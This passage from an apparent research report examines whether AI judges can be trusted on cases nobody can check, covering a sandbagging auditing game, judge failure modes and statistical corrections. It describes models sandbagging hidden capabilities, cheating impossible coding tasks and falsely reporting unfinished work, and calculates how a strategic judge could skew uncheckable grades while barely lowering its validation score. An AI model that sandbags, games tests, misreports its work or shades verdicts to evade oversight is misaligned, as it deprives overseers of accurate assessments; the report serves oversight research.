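| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

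The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than tossing a coin for each. After the first phase, it said it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy, but Cedar was a sandbagger. The scoring rule encouraged extreme estimates, so the team was probably less confident than its estimates suggest.

Reading transcripts failed because Cedar had learned to make the same innocent-looking mistakes as a real weaker model. An AI agent that helped to read the transcripts also accused Baobab, which was honest, partly because its 49.9% accuracy was suspiciously close to half. Changing the prompt worked no better, since honest models sometimes improved as much as the sandbaggers, even when the added text was unrelated, such as Bible verses. The probes pointed to Cedar on many tasks, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the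 blue team didn't trust them enough to act on them.

Fine-tuning worked best. A single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance in the models that were sandbagging on it, which is how the team caught Cedar. But fine-tuning also raised false alarms, because honest models learn from demonstrations too. For example, Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the team kept suspecting it.

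Oak is the most instructive case for anyone validating a judge, because the blue team took its honesty on other tasks as reassurance about the one task where it was sandbagging. The team never had time to train Oak on a hacking challenge. It trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement on the hacking challenges, and lowered its estimate that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one correct hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's hacking score by 35 points. Training on other tasks had worked on Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, and a demonstration from the science questions raised its hacking score by 17 points. It didn't work on Oak because Oak was sandbagging only on hacking.

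A determined team had built these models to be hard to catch, and both sandbaggers came from the same base model, Llama 3.3. Models that sandbag by accident might be easier to catch. In a practice game with simpler models, the blue team identified one of the two sandbaggers from transcripts and raised no false alarms. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought that models at the time probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without special training, though they offered no strong assurance. By September 2026, OpenAI had found that Astra could often escape monitors when instructed to, and wrote that the company would likely be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

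### Why grading is a special case

If a judge gives a weak safety argument 7 out of 10, it is hard to call the score a mistake, because experts often give such arguments different scores. *Propensities Please* (2026) tests whether recent models sandbag when their instructions give them a reason to. It counts an answer as sandbagged only if the answer is wrong and an AI judge, reading the model's reasoning, finds that the model submitted it deliberately. When a grade can't be checked, nobody can establish even that it is wrong.

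Disagreement among experts also makes small distortions harder to detect. Suppose a judge reverses 5% of its grades at random. On checkable cases where it would otherwise be 97% accurate, its accuracy falls to 92.3%. In a sample of 200, that is a drop of nearly four standard errors, which a developer who knew the original figure would notice. If an honest judge would agree with an expert on 80% of uncheckable cases, the same reversals lower agreement to 77%. In a sample of the same size, that is a drop of about one standard error, too small to distinguish from chance. If the judge reverses only grades on which experts split evenly, average agreement doesn't change.

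Reading the judge's explanation may not help either. When an automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice at first thought the grader was faulty because the model's account of its work was so convincing. Comparing that account with the code showed that the model had misstated the numbers it used. A verdict on a research plan usually comes with a persuasive account too, but there is nothing like code to check it against.

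The best remedy from the auditing game, training, is also hard to apply here. Training restores hidden ability if somebody can supply a correct demonstration, or at least recognise a correct answer and reward it, but nobody can reliably do either for uncheckable grades. Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers may have to train on tasks they can verify and hope the improvement carries over. They cite Oak as a reason to doubt that it will. They also warn that a model could treat easily verified tasks as likely to be training, perform well on them, and keep sandbagging elsewhere.

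One hopeful sign is that unlocking one subject often unlocked others. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because "ground truth in general" may be more salient to a model than the truth about biology in particular. If so, a model that is truthful about one kind of question may tend to be truthful about others. But this would not help with a judge that already grades the checkable cases correctly, because training on those cases would have nothing to correct.

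### Would the slips show?

The best argument against this is that selective failure is hard to keep up. A judge that grades thousands of items has to tell the checkable ones from the uncheckable ones every time, often with no memory of earlier items. Whenever it mistakes a checkable item for an uncheckable one and skews the grade, it leaves an error that people can find.

The size of this problem depends on how well the judge can tell checkable items from uncheckable ones. Nobody has published a figure for this, but judges may do it about as well as they recognise tests. If so, and if their estimates of checkability follow bell curves of equal width for the two kinds of item, a judge with an AUROC of 0.89, the best score in *EvalDetectBench*, could skew its verdicts on 28% of uncheckable items while mistakenly skewing 1% of checkable ones. At 0.76, the lowest score, it could skew only 9%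 of uncheckable items at the same 1% error rate.

On a validation set of 500 items, that 1% means about five extra mistakes, so a judge that could have scored 97% scores 96%. No developer would be alarmed, since nobody knows what the judge would have scored if it had graded honestly. Shading more items is riskier for the judge. If the better judge tried to shade half the uncheckable items, it would also misgrade about 4% of the checkable ones, and its score would fall to about 93%.

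The judge's mistakes would tend to be in the same direction, like those of Morris's biased adviser, and some would be on easy items. Five such mistakes in 500 items are too few to establish a pattern, but if someone read a hundred in 10,000, that might be enough.

Current models don't seem able to consistently avoid cheating. Even when told in the prompt that the environment was a benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, and its predecessor cheated almost as often as it did without being told.

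But a judge that gives false grades only on rare, important decisions, as the enemy in Sobel's model does, has far fewer chances to slip. Those decisions are also among the easiest to recognise as uncheckable. Oak could fail only at hacking without a sophisticated strategy, because training had tied its failure to a simple cue. The argument from slips is therefore weaker for a judge that gives false grades on a few important decisions than for one that slightly distorts many ordinary grades.

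## Where do judges without hidden aims go wrong?

A judge without hidden aims can still do worse on cases nobody can check, because those cases are often harder and bad grading habits last longer when nobody can point them out. If a later discovery shows that a judge misgraded such a case, the mistake alone doesn't prove that the judge was dishonest. Several ordinary faults could have caused it, and a judge can have most of them and still score well on validation.

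### Questions the judge can't answer

Grading an answer can be nearly as hard as working it out. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts marked six models' answers to all 200. Five of the models then acted as judges, choosing between pairs of answers in which one was right and the other wrong. Because the experts had marked the judges' own answers, the researchers could see how well each judge graded answers to questions it had itself got wrong.

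The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa.

| Judge | Questions it got right | Questions it got wrong | Questions it got wrong, with an expert's answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

If ties are ignored, GPT-4o's kappas of 0.78 and 0.30 correspond to agreement on about 89% and 65% of pairs. Phi-4 did slightly worse than chance on the questions it had got wrong.

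Most of GPT-4o's shortfall on those questions came from not knowing the answer, rather than from the questions being harder to grade. Its kappa on them rose to 0.83 when it was given an expert's answer, and fell to 0.16 when it used its own wrong answer as the reference. A judge in that position can still be honest, because it rejects the right answer believing it to be wrong.

These models date from 2024, and today's judges can answer many more questions. But validation sets contain questions people can answer, and a good judge will know most of those answers too. Suppose a judge grades 95% of cases correctly when it knows the answer and 60% when it doesn't. If it knows the answer to 90% of the validation items, it scores 91.5%. If it knows the answer to only 40% of the uncheckable cases, its accuracy on them is 74%.

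A mistake on a case the judge couldn't solve is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, because an honest judge would often make it too.

Giving the judge a correct answer is a good remedy, but nobody has one for an uncheckable case. The remedy can also fail on checkable cases. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench were wrong or relied on invalid reasoning. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in references that conflicted with the judges' beliefs, and the judges often failed to follow them. Ignoring a reference helps when it is wrong, and Krumdick and colleagues saw a judge correctly overrule a false one. But a judge that follows its own mistaken belief over a correct reference will make the error that the reference was meant to prevent.

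### Evidence the judge can't see

A capable judge will also miss errors if it can't see the relevant material. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge could also read the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

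On a larger set of claims, Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items a judge flags and the share of good items it doesn't flag. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text, where guessing would score 0.5, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for the missing source. In another test, the most relevant 11% of the source was enough to find 98% of the errors that a judge could find with the full text.

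Feedback from a judge that can't see the whole task can make work worse. Kumar and colleagues tested how well a model followed instructions, and its first answers met 84% of the constraints in its task. After the model revised its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the task, they met 70%. When it was told to revise without any feedback, they met 87%. Most real set-ups don't hide the whole task from the judge, but a judge that saw the user's request without the constraints did nearly as much damage. These measurements are more reliable than the theory behind them, because only 32 of the 81 predictions the researchers tested met the bar they had set in advance.

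Similarly, a judge that reviews a safety argument from its written summary can detect that a conclusion doesn't follow, but not that the researchers ran six experiments and reported only four. Validating the judge on self-contained exam questions won't reveal this weakness, because everything the judge needs is in the question.

### Passing too much

Some judges are much better at recognising good work than at catching bad work. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied feedback that AI models wrote on 366 faulty Python programs by school students. Human experts labelled each piece of feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid, and 14 models then judged the same feedback. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

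Overall accuracy hides this fault because most of the feedback was valid. If 90% of items are valid, a judge with those two rates scores

0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.889

or about 89%. That looks respectable, but a judge that accepted everything would score 90%. Kappa exposes the problem, since it comes to only about 0.25 here. In the actual data only about 7.5% of items were invalid, which flatters an agreeable judge even more.

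The same judge will look much worse on harder work, where more of the submissions are invalid. If half are invalid, its accuracy falls to about 60%, and 44% of the submissions it approves are invalid, even though neither of its two rates has changed. A developer who knows both rates can partly correct for this, as the next section covers, but the rates may also change when the work gets harder.

Agreeableness makes it harder to infer a motive from the direction of a judge's errors. These judges made false passes much more often than false rejections, as a judge that wanted bad work to pass would, but they had no obvious stake in a student's homework. The direction of the errors is better evidence of an aim if it changes with what the judge stands to gain.

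Some judges reject too much good work. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of answers to legal questions, the judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. It caught about 97% of the bad answers but accepted only 85% of the good ones, and it rejected some correct answers because they weren't specific enough. The D3-Gym judge described earlier erred only by being too strict. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the 14 judges of student feedback, caught 53.5% of the invalid items but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest rate of the 14. So developers need to measure both error rates for each judge and each type of work.

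### Labels that stand in for quality

When quality is hard to see, a judge may rely on something easier to see, such as who wrote the work. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented labels in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They gave six judges 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. After each response, they added a sentence describing it as, for example, the work of an educated writer or a text from 1950. They swapped the two labels and measured how much this changed the share of pairs in which the judge chose the first response. A judge that ignored the labels would not change its choices.

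The average shift was about 18 percentage points on factual explanations and 23 on creative writing. The largest was 74 points, when Qwen3-235B judged creative texts labelled as written by educated and uneducated writers. The judges' written reasons mentioned the label in about 10% of factual cases and 2% of creative ones, so someone reading them would usually have missed its influence. Labels for the writer's gender and ethnicity had little effect.

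The results for individual labels only partly support the idea that shortcuts get stronger as work gets harder to check. Labels for the type of author fit the pattern, moving GPT-4o by 6 points on factual explanations and 16 on creative writing. But date labels had a larger effect on factual explanations for five of the six judges, moving GPT-4o by 30 points there and 16 on creative writing. This may be reasonable, since a factual explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date than a story from 1950. The judges are also older models, and 100 pairs of each kind is a modest sample.

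An honest judge that can't decide between two texts might reasonably take a label as a clue, but the label can then decide a close case even if it has nothing to do with quality. Gupta and colleagues' judges changed their grades most on borderline responses. An argument that a new model is safe may carry the name of a respected laboratory or a more capable AI system, and a validation set of unlabelled answers can't show how much weight the judge would give that name.

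### Errors that judges share

A second judge can catch only the mistakes it doesn't share with the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how grading is affected when a judge and the model it grades tend to give the same wrong answers. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company or family, and understated the accuracy of stronger models.

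Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and accepts any answer that matches its own. A weaker model answers 60 correctly, including 57 that the judge also got right. On another 12 questions, both give the same wrong answer. The judge therefore accepts 69 answers and overstates the model's accuracy by nine points.

Now suppose a stronger model gets 95 right, but the judge got only 78 of those right itself. If the two also give the same wrong answer on three others, the judge accepts 81 answers and understates the model's accuracy by 14 points. So an honest judge could underrate a more capable successor simply because it couldn't follow the successor's correct answers.

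Adding judges helps less than it might seem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and a stronger one among accurate frontier models, even from different companies. If every pair of judges had a correlation of 0.21, averaging ten verdicts would reduce random error only as much as

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent judges would. No number of extra judges would bring this above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. In up to 28% of its comparisons between systems, one seemed significantly better only if the analysis ignored shared errors.

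The judges of student feedback also caught largely the same mistakes. A majority vote of all 14 caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. If each judge had independently caught 25%, at least half of them would have objected to only about 4% of the invalid items. Jain and colleagues caught more by rejecting any item to which at least four judges objected, but this still caught only 30.9%, because changing the voting rule can't catch mistakes that hardly any judge noticed.

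Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two judges of another type, called "decision models", from separate vendors. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they reasoned at length. The paper suggests several possible causes, including shared training habits and disagreement among the human raters.

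Disagreement among raters matters because several judges who reject a label may be right, as two judges were about the faulty HaluEval labels. A person can check the evidence to see who is right on checkable cases, but on uncheckable cases, judges who agree because they share a mistake look the same as judges who agree because they are right.

### Mistakes that reviewers don't catch

Bowkis and colleagues argue that these problems could lead people to release a dangerous model even if no AI system is trying to deceive them. They consider a plan in which AI agents research whether the next model is safe. The agents produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If the probability is high enough, developers release that model and use it to help assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first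 agents have no hidden aims.

Much of the research consists of tasks with clear criteria, such as writing the code for an experiment. Other tasks lack clear criteria but are still easy to supervise, such as identifying a bus in a picture. The problems arise in the hard-to-supervise tasks described earlier. One is judging what a test result, such as a model's measured honesty in made-up scenarios, means for the model's behaviour in the real world. Another is combining many uncertain results into one estimate.

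If people train agents on flawed judgements, the agents will learn some of the flaws. Human researchers make mistakes too, but training tends to leave AI with the mistakes that reviewers miss. Suppose 100 pieces of an agent's research contain errors, and reviewers catch 80 of them. Training against the errors they catch might reduce those from 80 to 4 while leaving the other 20 untouched. The work now contains far fewer errors, but reviewers miss 83% of those that remain, compared with 20% before. They also have more reason to trust the work, because they rarely find anything wrong with it.

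Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers won't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read carefully, and some of it may rest on arguments that no person can follow.

Combining the results creates a separate problem, because a safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound on its own terms. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide some evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. To put numbers on this, suppose each paper has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it is scheming. Each reassuring result then favours safety by a factor of 3, and ten independent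 ones would favour it by

3^10 = 59,049

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is false, and that if it is, the papers would be just as reassuring about a scheming model as about a safe one. The ten results then favour safety by a factor of only about 20, and more papers based on the same theory could not raise it further. If people began with a 10% chance that the model was scheming, treating the papers as independent would lower that chance to about 1 in 530,000, while the correct calculation lowers it only to about 1 in 180.

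In most fields, people eventually discover such errors because later experiments fail or products break. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this is a poor safeguard here, since the discovery might come only after a dangerous model is in use.

People who know that AI research contains errors they can't find could reasonably give all of it less weight, which would lead to slower progress instead of false confidence. But how much less weight they should give it depends on how often the work is wrong and how far its errors overlap, and people can't measure either very well on work they can't check.

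Current models provide some evidence for the first part of the argument. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 system card, which reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of its attempts at impossible coding tasks. They also cite Ryan Greenblatt's 2026 account of AI models overselling incomplete work, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 sometimes lied about finishing impossible coding tasks. Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model, also cheated in peralice's test, though on a different kind of task. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, because a model can't pass them honestly. People know about all these cases because somebody could check the work.

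### Training that rewards a bluff

A model may pass off unfinished work as complete with no further aim, because it has learned that the claim is rewarded. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies when this happens, using a task that is itself a form of judging. A model reads a short program and answers either "correct" or "buggy". If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. No test can confirm "correct", because a program may pass every test and still contain a bug.

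Suppose training pays r for a confirmed bug and b for the answer "correct", and that the model's attempts to demonstrate a bug succeed with probability p. On a buggy program, an honest attempt earns p × r on average, while a false "correct" always earns b. Training should therefore favour honesty when

p × r > b

If attempts succeed 70% of the time and a confirmed bug earns a reward of 1, then a reward of 0.8 for answering "correct" favors bluffing, while a reward of 0.6 favors honesty.

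Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on small models with programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run above the threshold, where honesty was rewarded more than bluffing, ended with the model mostly bluffing. Most runs well below the threshold did. Some runs just below it recovered because the model got better at finding valid demonstrations before it came to rely on bluffing. When they instead rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's original success rate, finding more valid demonstrations no longer increased the reward, and every run below the threshold ended with the model mostly bluffing.

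Increasing the reward for honesty also helps only up to a point. When an honest attempt earned three times as much as the bluff on average, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. They had become too suspicious instead of too agreeable, and a measure that counted only the bugs they reported would have made them look excellent.

On one set of logic puzzles, the researchers fitted a probe to the model's internal activity before this training. The probe could still read the right answer after the model had learned to bluff. The model was therefore misreporting something it still represented correctly, which makes it dishonest by the definition used for judges. Learning which answer was rewarded was enough to produce this behavior, without any further aim.

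Bottman and Oblomkov chose rewards that would produce bluffing in some runs, so their experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it. A developer with a set of programs containing known bugs would also catch a bluffing model easily, because the model would call nearly all of them correct. They rewarded a verdict of "correct" on every program, so the model had no reason to learn which bugs people could find. Penalising a false "correct" only when tests exposed the bug would give it a reason to.

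### Choosing work that people can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a reply to Bowkis and colleagues on Anthropic's research blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner argue that developers could avoid much of this by giving automated researchers only problems with objective measures. They argue that many faults in AI models, including deception and flattery, already have public benchmarks, so developers can test whether a fix works with a benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment.

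Their agents, which run on Claude Opus 4.8, propose ways to train a fault out of a small model. Each agent tries to raise the model's score on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. If the model doesn't improve on every benchmark, the overall score is zero, and a method fails if it significantly harms the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. An agent can't win in this set-up by writing a persuasive paper, which addresses one of the main worries about AI research.

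The approach works by leaving out the hard-to-supervise tasks. Chen and colleagues name two problems they set aside: how to supervise AI on work that people can't judge for themselves, and how to get a model to report what it knows (the vault problem). Anyone who wants to rely on a judge for uncheckable cases needs an answer to both.

AI judges also grade the free-form answers in some of the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues validated every benchmark extensively before using it, but a judge that is too agreeable or relies on shortcuts could still reward a method for making a model sound honest. Another instance of Opus 4.8 reviews and approves the agents' code before training, so it may miss the same problems the agents did. Even if all ten scores improve, someone still has to decide whether these are the right ten faults to measure and whether a model without them is safe enough to release.

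## Can statistics make up for the missing cases?

A developer who can't exclude the uncheckable cases could treat them as missing data. The judge has graded every item, but people know the correct grade for only some of them. Statisticians have worked on missing data for decades, and researchers now use some of their methods to correct the scores that AI judges produce. Whether a method works depends mainly on why the correct grades are missing.

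Suppose an AI judge has marked 1,000 items "pass" or "fail". People can check 800 of these grades and find that 768, or 96%, are right. The judge's overall accuracy could then be anywhere from 76.8%, if the other 200 grades are all wrong, to 96.8%, if they are all right. Narrowing that range requires a further assumption, because accuracy on the unchecked 200 could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Checking more easy items doesn't narrow the range. With 80,000 checkable items and 20,000 uncheckable ones, it would be the same, because its width equals the share of missing labels. If only 2% were missing, a developer who cared about the average could ignore them, but a developer who wanted the judge for those cases could not.

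Assumptions can narrow the range. If the judge does at least as well as chance on the 200 hard items, and no better than it did on the 800, its overall accuracy is between 86.8% and 96%. The first assumption may not hold. Phi-4 did slightly worse than chance on questions it had got wrong, and a strategic judge that knew the right grades could do far worse than chance.

### Why the labels are missing

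Labels are "missing completely at random" if every item had the same chance of getting one. If the developer had picked the 800 labeled items at random, accuracy on the other 200 would also be 96%, give or take three points.

Labels are "missing at random" if the chance of getting one depends only on something the developer has recorded. Suppose the developer labels half the mathematics items and a tenth of the law items, choosing at random within each subject. The developer can then restore the original balance between the subjects by counting each labelled law item ten times and each labelled mathematics item twice.

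Labels are "missing not at random" if the chance that a label is missing depends on the unknown answer, or on something related to the answer that nobody recorded. This will often be true when labels are missing because the cases are hard, since whatever stops people from finding the answer may also mislead the judge.

Weighting also requires every type of item to have some chance of being labeled. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) calls this condition positivity or overlap. A labeled item that had a one-in-ten chance of being labeled counts ten times, but no weight works for an item that had no chance. So even a developer who knew exactly which items were uncheckable couldn't reweight the other 800 to represent them.

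*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which reviews ways to correct a judge's scores, assumes that labels are missing completely at random. This assumption fits an audit in which the developer picks items at random and can label every item picked, but it is a poor fit for a validation set built from questions that happened to have answer keys.

### Patients without a biopsy

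Medical researchers have long had a similar problem. Patients whose scans look normal seldom have a biopsy, so doctors rarely learn whether the scan missed a cancer. Researchers who measure a scan's accuracy only on patients who had a biopsy get a distorted estimate, an error known as verification bias.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients who have a biopsy, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

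But 360 patients with normal scans never had a biopsy. If cancer is as common among them as among the 40 who did, about 50 of the 400 patients with normal scans have it, along with about 67 of the 100 with abnormal scans. The scan then detects only 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

An AI monitor that flags a coding agent's harmful actions can look better than it is for the same reason, because people investigate most of the flagged actions and few of the others. With the same numbers, the monitor would seem to catch 91% of harmful actions but would actually catch about 57%.

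Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. It assumes that the scan result alone determined a patient's chance of having a biopsy. If doctors also chose patients with worrying symptoms, cancer would probably be more common among the 40 than among the other 360, and the correction would be too large. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, point out that researchers can't test this assumption without the missing information.

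The correction also depends heavily on very few patients. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected figure would be 87%, and if they had found none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers simulated studies of 5,000 patients that verified the diagnosis in only 10%, mostly those with high test results. The corrected results were about as imprecise as those of a study that had only 100 patients but verified all of them.

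Researchers have often missed the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which Greenes and Begg found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980.

### Defendants who stayed in jail

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, describe a related gap in bail decisions. A model predicts which defendants would fail to return to court if released, but people learn the outcome only for defendants the court did release. The court may also have noticed something not in the records, such as how a defendant behaved at the hearing. Jailed defendants may therefore differ from released ones with identical records, and adjusting for the records won't remove the difference.

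The underlying difficulty, which D'Amour (2025) describes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the data for testing a new system come from the decisions people want to improve. An AI judge would have the same problem if its own verdicts determined which research anyone followed up.

Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using differences between courts. A lenient court releases some defendants whom a strict one would have jailed, so its records show what happens to them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2025) shows when such differences are enough to determine a model's error rate exactly, and gives bounds on the rate when they aren't.

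A developer could use differences between reviewers in much the same way. Suppose items go to reviewers at random. Generalists can check 60% of items, and the judge is right on 98% of those. Specialists can check 80%, including everything the generalists can, and the judge is right on 96%. Its accuracy on the items that only specialists can check must then be

(0.80 × 0.96 − 0.60 × 0.98) / 0.20 = 0.90

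or 90%. This is useful evidence that the judge does worse as cases get harder. But the specialists can't check the last 20% either, just as even the most lenient court never learns what the defendants it jailed would have done.

### Fifty hard cases

The most direct remedy is to find the correct grades for some of the hard cases, which may take much more time or money than an ordinary check. Suppose the developer picks 50 of the 200 at random, establishes the correct grade for each, and finds that the judge got 45 right. The judge's estimated accuracy on the hard group is then 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 96%. This narrows the range for overall accuracy from 20 points to about three and a half, from 92.5% to 95.9%, which checking more easy cases could not have done.

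The draw has to be random. If experts instead chose the 50 cases they found easiest, the developer would know nothing about the judge's accuracy on the other 150, and accuracy on all 200 could be anywhere from 22.5% to 97.5%. A similar problem arises if experts draw 50 cases at random but can settle only 40 of them. If the judge is right on 37 of those 40, its accuracy on the full 50 is between 74% and 94%, before allowing for sampling error.

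A random sample can also miss rare failures. If the judge gave false grades on only two of the 200 cases, a sample of 50 would miss both 56% of the time. Those two could be the ones that mattered most, like the lie that Sobel's enemy saves for an important occasion. It therefore makes sense to check the highest-stakes cases individually.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs 32.5% fewer labels than random selection to estimate a judge's agreement with people. The method draws several random subsets and has people label the one on which the judge's agreement with other AI models is closest to its agreement with those models on the full set. But it relies on the other models to identify representative items, which is risky on hard cases if those models share the judge's mistakes. It also assumes that people can label any item the method picks.

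### Correcting many grades with a few labels

Developers often want to know how good a model's work is overall, and use the judge only to find out. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method for this that combines many cheap predictions with a few true labels. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the share of work that deserves to pass is estimated by

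(average judge grade on unlabelled items) − (average of judge grade minus true grade on labelled items)

Suppose a judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers. Experts label another 200 answers from the same source and pass 132, while the judge passes 144. The judge's pass rate is 6 points too high on the labelled answers, so the corrected estimate of the pass rate is 64%. If the judge wrongly passed 16 of the 200 and wrongly failed 4, the 95% interval is plus or minus 4.4 points. The 200 labels alone would give an interval of plus or minus 6.6 points, and the developer would need about 446 labels to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

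The method doesn't require an accurate judge, because a poor one widens the interval without biasing the estimate. But the labelled and unlabelled items must come from the same population, and the judge must be independent of the labels used to correct it.

Song and colleagues tested the correction without that independence, using 46,418 records of house prices. When they trained the predictor partly on the labels they then used for the correction, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only about half the time for three of the four quantities they estimated. A developer who chooses a judge's instructions by their score on a validation set, then reuses those labels for the correction, makes a milder form of the same mistake. The correction needs fresh labels.

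Labelling only easy answers violates the other requirement. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 answers are easy and 2,000 are hard, and the judge's pass rate is 1 percentage point too high on the easy ones and 30 points too high on the hard ones. If the judge passes 75% of all the answers, the true pass rate is 68.2%. A developer with labels only for easy answers would subtract 1 point and get 74%. Labelling more easy answers would narrow the confidence interval around 74% and make the wrong estimate look more certain.

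Song and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of failure by making expensive houses two, five or ten times as likely to have a label. Every method they tried gave biased results, including an ordinary analysis of the labelled houses alone. The bias generally grew as this ratio increased.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses a different correction, based on the judge's sensitivity and specificity:

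true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A judge like those that marked feedback for school students might accept 96% of valid work and catch 25% of invalid work. If half the work is invalid, the judge passes 85.5% of the total. The formula then gives 0.105 / 0.21, or 50%, which is correct even if the developer measured the two rates on mostly valid work.

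But the formula works only if the two rates stay the same. If the judge catches only 15% of invalid work when the work gets harder, it passes 90.5%, and the formula gives 74% instead of 50%. The error is this large because the formula divides by 0.21, which multiplies any error in the rates nearly fivefold. The error would be smaller with a better judge, because the denominator would be larger.

### How many labels can a judge save?

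Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit on how much such corrections can help when the judge agrees with the true grades at least half the time, but no more often than the model it grades is right. In that case, no unbiased method that works from the grades alone can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half, however many items the judge grades.

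For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge grades 900 of them correctly, with its mistakes split evenly between false passes and false rejections. The judge rejects 50 wrong answers and 50 right ones, so half its rejections are mistakes. Adding unlimited grades from this judge to 1,000 true labels is only as useful as having about 1,250 true labels.

If the judge's 100 mistakes were all false rejections, the labels would give as precise an estimate as 1,800 labels without the judge. A judge that passed everything would also be right 90% of the time, but it would not make the estimate any more precise.

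Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in practice were often smaller than the limit allows. On MMLU and MT-Bench, a judge's pass-or-fail grades more than doubled the value of the labels only when a strong judge graded a much weaker model. The models they tested are now old, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model it grades, not on how capable either is.

The limit doesn't apply where grading is much easier than doing the work. If a judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, each label could in principle be worth up to eight labels without the judge. But the limit is likely to matter when an older judge grades a more capable successor, or when the judge finds a safety question as hard as the model did. If a developer needed 400 expert labels for such cases, the judge could save at most 200. The other 200 would take 700 hours at three and a half hours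 each, the time D3-Gym's validated scripts took.

### A good average with a weak group

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, tested a judge that looked acceptable on average but did badly on one type of task. They had a version of Qwen3.5-35B compare 485 pairs of answers from the benchmark RewardBench 2 in both orders. With strict instructions, the judge picked the answer the dataset prefers in 773 of 970 comparisons (79.7%), enough to pass the test they had set in advance.

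On pairs that test whether an answer follows precise instructions, the judge succeeded in only 58 of 154 comparisons (37.7%), compared with 87.6% on all other pairs. Usami and colleagues count ties as failures, so the 37.7% doesn't mean that the judge did worse than guessing. They present the figure as a description of these pairs, without an interval.

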